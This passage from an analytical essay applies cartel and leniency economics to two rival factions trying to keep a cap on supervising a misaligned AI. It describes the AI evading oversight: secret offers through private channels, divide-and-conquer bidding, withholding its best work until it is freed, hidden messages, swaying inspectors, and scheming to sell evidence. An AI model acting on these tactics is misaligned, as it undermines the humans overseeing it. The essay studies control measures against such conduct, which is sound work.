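| Case | Parties to the agreement | Size of the prize | Secrecy | Route of discovery | Did the agreement survive? |
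|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | Eight governments, then all UN members | Hostages' lives, and at least $125 million for kidnappers since 2008 | Governments denied paying | Reporters' inquiries | Yes, but without enforcement |
| Kansas and Missouri | Two states | Company headquarters, then a $3 billion stadium | Little, since both states made public offers | None needed | Badly strained |
| Joe Smith | The NBA's teams | One player, with contracts worth up to $86 million | Hidden contracts | A quarrel between his agents | Yes |
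| Kawhi Leonard | The NBA's 30 teams | One star, with endorsements worth $66 million | Payments through four companies | A bankruptcy, a podcast and then an inquiry | Yes |
| Cortés | None | An empire | Prisoners freed at night | The conquerors' own accounts | There was none to break |

Routine checks did not expose either of the NBA deals. Investigators got leads only after a quarrel in one case and a bankruptcy in the other, both unrelated to enforcing the cap. The cap survived because the league could still punish those who cheated and there was always another season. Leonard never won a championship with the Clippers, but if he had, the other 29 teams could have competed again the following year, whereas B may not be able to compete again.

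The table is also limited to deals that somebody discovered, so it probably makes secret deals look clumsier and shorter-lived than they usually are. In the Clippers inquiry, three of the team's four deals came to light only because investigators were already looking into the fourth. If Aspiration had stayed in business, all four might still be secret. In 2000, the league's commissioner said that many reports of informal deals had turned out to be rumours. Some of the teams in those reports were surely innocent, but others may have made deals and left less written evidence than Minnesota did.

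The outsiders in these cases were no more capable than the people they dealt with, except for any advantage Cortés had in weapons and experience. Smith's agents quarreled in court, and Aspiration's co-founder threatened by text message to tell Leonard everything if the Clippers didn't sign. An AI able to plan a war would probably be more careful. But players and kidnappers mostly wanted money, so the Clippers didn't have A's other reason to refuse, the danger from the outsider itself.

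## What would make the limit hold

A and B have no higher authority to punish a breach, so they need to make the AI's offer less attractive before either accepts it. In the starting case, A's chance of winning is q = 0.9 with secret help and r = 0.3 if B discovers the deal in time, and the danger from the AI reduces the value of accepting by k = 0.1 of the prize. A prefers the limit only if d, the chance of discovery in time, is above 0.5. At d = 0.2, accepting is worth 0.68 of the prize to A, compared with 0.5 for refusing.

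Governments have long experience of breaking up cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into penalties, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design and governance, and adapts each one to groups of AI agents. A and B would have to choose carefully among these methods, because they want to break up a secret deal between one of them and the AI while preserving the cap, which is itself a kind of cartel. For example, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price increases, because the announcements helped them coordinate. A and B need more announcements of that kind to help them coordinate on the cap.

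### Offers that both sides see

A and B could agree that any request from the AI for computers, permissions or lighter supervision must go to both of them at once. This copies the public opening of sealed bids, which Stigler considered the ideal way to expose a price cut. Each side would keep a private channel for military advice, and the AI would make its requests in a shared one. If A switched off some logs without a corresponding request in the shared channel, A would have broken the rule. The rule raises d because B wouldn't need to show what the AI had given in return.

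An AI that wants a secret deal will make its offer in the private channel. Stigler noted that a seller could similarly get around public bidding by bribing the purchasing officer. The AI could also present its request as technical advice. Even the shared channel might not be safe, since Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages to one another in ordinary text. A's leaders might also keep quiet about a private request, as the Clippers apparently did despite the NBA's reporting rule.

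Openness could even help the AI, because its divide-and-conquer strategy works only if each side can see the other's terms, which a shared channel would show. The AI could announce that it will help whichever side frees it first. A and B could weaken that threat with a waiting period of, say, 60 days, during which neither may accept an offer and both can tighten their supervision of the AI.

### A reward for the side that reports

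In 1978, the US Department of Justice began offering lenient treatment to cartel members who confessed, but it kept so much discretion over who would benefit that very few did. In 1993, it made full amnesty automatic for the first member to report a cartel that nobody was yet investigating. Even after an investigation began, the first to report could qualify if the department still lacked enough evidence to convict. Applications rose more than tenfold, according to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*. The European Union later adopted a similar policy, and the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by being the first to reveal a cartel.

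Spagnolo argues that rewarding the first member to confess can deter cartels with much smaller penalties than ordinary enforcement needs. The reward only has to make betrayal more profitable than loyalty for one member, whereas ordinary penalties have to make the whole cartel unprofitable. Foreseeing a betrayal, the other members may never join. In his model, a bounty paid out of the other members' fines could deter every cartel without any inspections. The bounty can't be larger than those fines, or members could profit by taking turns to confess.

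Suppose B promises A a reward worth x, as a share of the prize, for refusing the AI's offer and reporting it. The reward could be money or a small piece of the disputed territory. A now accepts the AI's offer only if d is below

d* = (q − 1/2 − k − x)/(q − r).

A reward of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. If d is 0.2, B has to offer more than 0.18 to change A's decision. A's secret deal would cut B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.22, so B would benefit from giving A anything up to 0.28 to prevent it. The difference between 0.18 and 0.28 is k, the danger the AI poses to A. If the AI were harmless, B could never gain by outbidding it, because A would gain exactly as much from the deal as B would lose.

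A could invent approaches from the AI to collect the reward. B would therefore want to see logs, but A controls them. A more serious problem is that A could report a small request from the AI, take B's money and accept the large offer. It would probably also gain B's trust. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) show in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* that firms may similarly set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it in order to protect a more valuable one. Idowu and colleagues suggest making rewards smaller the longer a colluder waits. This would discourage A from trying out the deal before deciding whether to confess, but it wouldn't prevent a sacrificial report.

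A cartel member also has several partners who might confess first, whereas A's leaders share their secret only with the AI and a few officials. The United States extended leniency to individuals in 1994, and Spagnolo thinks this can push a company to confess before one of its managers does. B could offer A's engineers money and asylum. For d to reach 0.5 when five people know about the deal, each would need about a 13% chance of telling B in time. An earlier calculation assumed a 2% chance per year without any reward. A's leaders would presumably respond by telling fewer people.

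### How well leniency has worked

Leniency is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the cartels it prevents. As Spagnolo points out, a perfectly successful programme would eventually produce no convictions, and a rise in convictions might just mean there are more cartels.

Economists have looked for indirect evidence. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartel cases should change if leniency works and tests the model on 20 years of American indictments. The results were consistent with leniency both deterring and exposing cartels. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) compares cases in the EU, which introduced leniency in 1996, with cases in Spain, which did so in 2008. The average lifetime of discovered cartels roughly doubled at first and roughly halved in the long run. This would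 make sense if leniency caused the weakest cartels to collapse straight away, leaving the sturdier ones to be found, and made later cartels harder to sustain.

The effect may not last. Lapenta's background note for the OECD, *The future of leniency programmes* (2023), reports that leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta doubts that this is because there were fewer cartels to report, since some studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected has hardly changed. One possible reason for the decline is that authorities came to rely on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves, so firms had less to fear from staying silent.

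B therefore can't replace spies and analysts with rewards. The comparison also assumes that somebody can punish those who don't confess, but there may be nobody left to do so once A has won.

### Letting the rival match

Under a matching clause, B may concede to the AI whatever A concedes. If A's concessions are public, the clause removes the advantage of going first. A should then keep the cap, which is worth 0.5, because conceding would lead to both sides freeing the AI, which is worth 0.4.

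If concessions are secret, the clause could make matters worse. If B agrees only to match, discovery just returns A to an even chance. That raises r to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.75, so A accepts the AI's offer more readily than it would without the clause.

Matching also means the AI has to persuade only one side to get unsupervised computers from both. If each step looks harmless, A and B might match each other's small concessions until little supervision is left.

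A and B could instead agree that if A broke the cap, it would have to give B everything it had received from the AI. A missile design would then arm both sides, and a key to B's military cipher would become worthless once B saw it. This would bring q back towards 0.5 without freeing a second AI. But B would still have to discover the deal first, and A would have little reason to hand over everything.

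### A looser cap

Stigler thought a cartel with weak enforcement should either ask less of its members or limit the agreement to matters it can police. A and B could do both by letting the AI have as many monitored computers as it can use and banning only unmonitored ones.

This lowers q if the AI gives much of its help in return for the concessions the cap allows. Suppose both sides now get good enough help openly that a secret deal would raise A's chance of winning only to 0.75. The permitted concessions add 0.03 to each side's danger, and the secret deal would add a further 0.07 to A's. The threshold is then (0.75 − 0.5 − 0.07)/(0.75 − 0.3), or 0.4. If B has only a 20% chance of finding out, the open help would have to be good enough that a secret deal could raise A's chance to at most about 0.64.

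This remedy is weak because the AI decides how good the open help is. An AI that wants autonomy can withhold its best work until somebody grants that autonomy. In that case, q stays at 0.9, and both sides have taken on extra danger for very little benefit.

Like Kansas with its stadium bonds, A could also offer something the cap doesn't count, such as an internet connection. A and B have to define supervision more precisely if the cap is looser on everything else.

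### One AI for both sides

A and B could share a single AI and let both staffs read every log, so the AI would have no private channel to either side. Two states preparing to fight each other would hardly use the same AI to plan their campaigns. But rival companies might share one for safety research, and rival parties for drafting budgets.

The two sides would have to decide how the AI should weigh their interests. If they agree about the facts, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI should give each side's interests a fixed weight and maximise the total. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when the two sides have different beliefs.

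Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which works like a bet, but no fixed weighting of their interests can produce it. Critch and Russell prove that the best arrangements of this kind shift the AI's priorities towards whoever predicted its observations better.

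Giving more weight to the side whose predictions prove right could cause trouble between A and B. Suppose A thinks their border has an 80% chance of staying quiet in any month, and B thinks the chance is 40%. If the AI starts with equal weights, after three quiet months it will give A's interests eight times the weight of B's. B agreed to this rule because it expected to be right, but it now gets little from the shared AI and might welcome a private offer. If the AI also compiles the border reports, it can influence which side appears to have been right. Keeping the weights equal would avoid these problems, although at the outset both sides would expect to gain less.

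Critch and Russell assume that both principals know what policy the AI will follow, and they say that aligning an AI with even one person's values is already very difficult. A misaligned AI would not follow the agreed weights once it could avoid doing so, so sharing the AI changes k little. Sharing does give both sides the same help, which keeps q near 0.5. It also lets B's staff read anything the AI writes to A, so the AI would have to find another way to reach A's leaders alone.

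### Inspection and military secrets

B could learn much more by sending inspectors into A's data centres. The main objection is that whatever reveals a secret deal also reveals military secrets. To rule out an unmonitored block of computers, B's inspectors would need to know where all of A's computers are and roughly what each one does. If they read the logs, they would see A's war plans, which B could use to defeat A without any secret help from an AI. If A restricts the inspectors to protect its plans, it can hide the deal wherever they can't look. There may be no level of access that lets B rule out a deal without putting A at risk of defeat.

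Suppose without inspections both sides would eventually free the AI, which would leave A with 0.4. With inspections, both keep the cap, and A has 0.5 minus whatever it loses because B knows more about its forces. A should agree only if that loss is below 0.1. Both sides give up secrets, but one may lose more than the other. If A hides its missiles in forests and B keeps its own on submarines, a map of buildings and power lines hurts A much more than B.

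A neutral inspector could partly solve this problem by visiting both countries and telling each side only whether the other was keeping to the cap. The inspector could confirm that somebody in A was reading the logs without seeing A's war plans. Some construction projects already use similar outsiders, whom Idowu and colleagues call probity advisers, who sit in on procurement meetings only to watch for side deals.

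If the inspector checked a randomly chosen fifth of A's computer halls every month and always recognised an unmonitored block, he would have a 49% chance of finding it within three months and a 74% chance within six. The three-month chance is just short of the 50% that B needs in the starting case. But A could put the block in a hall it hadn't declared, and the inspector would have no chance of finding it unless B's spies told him where to look.

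Both sides would have to trust this inspector a lot. A would worry about leaks to B, and B would worry that A had bribed or fooled him. People who oversee an industry for years also tend to adopt its outlook, so some agencies rotate their staff. The AI would also have a strong incentive to influence him, since one false report could hide its deal from B for months.

### Paying the AI to come forward

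The remaining remedy is to give the AI a better alternative. Redwood Research wants developers to offer misaligned AIs payment for open cooperation. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib gives the basic reason: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." In return for payment, the AI might show how it can hide its reasoning, point out security flaws or reveal the signals its copies use to coordinate. A and B could also reward the AI for reporting any official who seeks a secret deal.

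Redwood thinks an AI probably won't suggest such a bargain unless something prompts it to consider one, so developers should regularly ask the AI about it. They should also keep detailed records, because better tools may later show whether the AI kept its word. Redwood sees the early AI as choosing between allying with people and allying with later, more capable AIs. People have the advantage that they already exist and can negotiate openly, but unfortunately A's leaders have that advantage too.

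A rough calculation shows how much an open deal must offer the AI to match a secret one. Suppose the unsupervised computers are worth 1 to the AI. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that B will discover the secret deal and have it stopped, and a 60% chance that A will otherwise keep its promise, the secret deal is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it also thinks there is a 60% chance that people will honour an open deal, they must offer something worth at least 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. That may be easy if the AI has modest aims, but an AI that wants power would value few harmless rewards at 80% of its freedom. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the open reward needs to be worth only 0.5, so better detection reduces how much people must offer.

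A standing reward for evidence would also make A less willing to deal, because the AI could take A's computers and then sell B proof of the deal. If A thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance of this happening before the AI's help becomes decisive, on top of the original 20% risk, A does better by refusing. This is the race to confess that Spagnolo describes, in a conspiracy with only two members.

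There has been one small test of paying an AI to be open. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers made the donation. But offering money affected the model's behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that an approved way to object can make a difference, but gives little support to the idea that payment does. The test also didn't offer the model a choice between an open deal and a secret one.

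#### Objections to paying

Payment might start the bidding that the cap is supposed to prevent. Once a developer has offered the AI something for its honesty, the AI can ask A for more, and then go to B. To avoid this, A and B could make one joint offer and agree never to raise it. But each would then have to trust the other not to add to it privately, which is the problem they started with.

Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Transformer gives the example of a developer who offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Here, the AI might tempt A's minister into a deal just to collect the reward for exposing him.

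The developer may not have the authority to promise what the AI wants. It can offer money or computing time, but it can't promise legal rights or guarantee that A, B or a later government will let the AI keep what it was given. A and B have more authority, but their governments might consider it absurd or treasonous to negotiate with a system they know is misaligned. Salib also doubts that confessing is a good bargain for the AI, because the developer may then retrain it or never release it.

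A developer could instead use penalties to train an AI not to propose private deals. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to collude, and a large enough penalty for high prices almost eliminated the collusion. However, everyone could see those prices, whereas a capable AI might learn to make its offers only when nobody was checking. Punishing a particular model is also difficult, as Idowu and colleagues note, because a developer can release a slightly altered copy under a new name.

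### Two remedies together

Suppose A and B each deposit a reward worth 0.1 of the prize with a neutral country, which will pay it to the other side if that side refuses and reports an approach by the AI. They also improve detection, through neutral inspections and offers to each other's engineers, until d reaches 0.4. The table compares what A can expect from accepting and from reporting. If B has already accepted its own secret deal, A is as likely to discover it as B is to discover A's.

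| Remedies | If B keeps to the cap: accept | If B keeps to the cap: report | If B has secretly accepted: accept | If B has secretly accepted: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Better detection (d = 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reward of 0.1 (d = 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Neither remedy is enough by itself. With both in place, each faction does better by reporting the offer whatever the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

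The margin is only 0.04. If the AI convinces A's leaders that they would lose 0.05 of the prize by freeing it, instead of 0.1, accepting is worth 0.61 and they take the deal. A similar problem arises if the AI can win the contest for A before any inspector visits, because d falls to zero and the reward for reporting then has to exceed 0.3. B would still gain by offering that much, because it would lose 0.4 if A took the deal. But B's leaders would have to tell their people that they had promised a rival almost a third of what was at stake for turning down an offer that B might never be able to verify.
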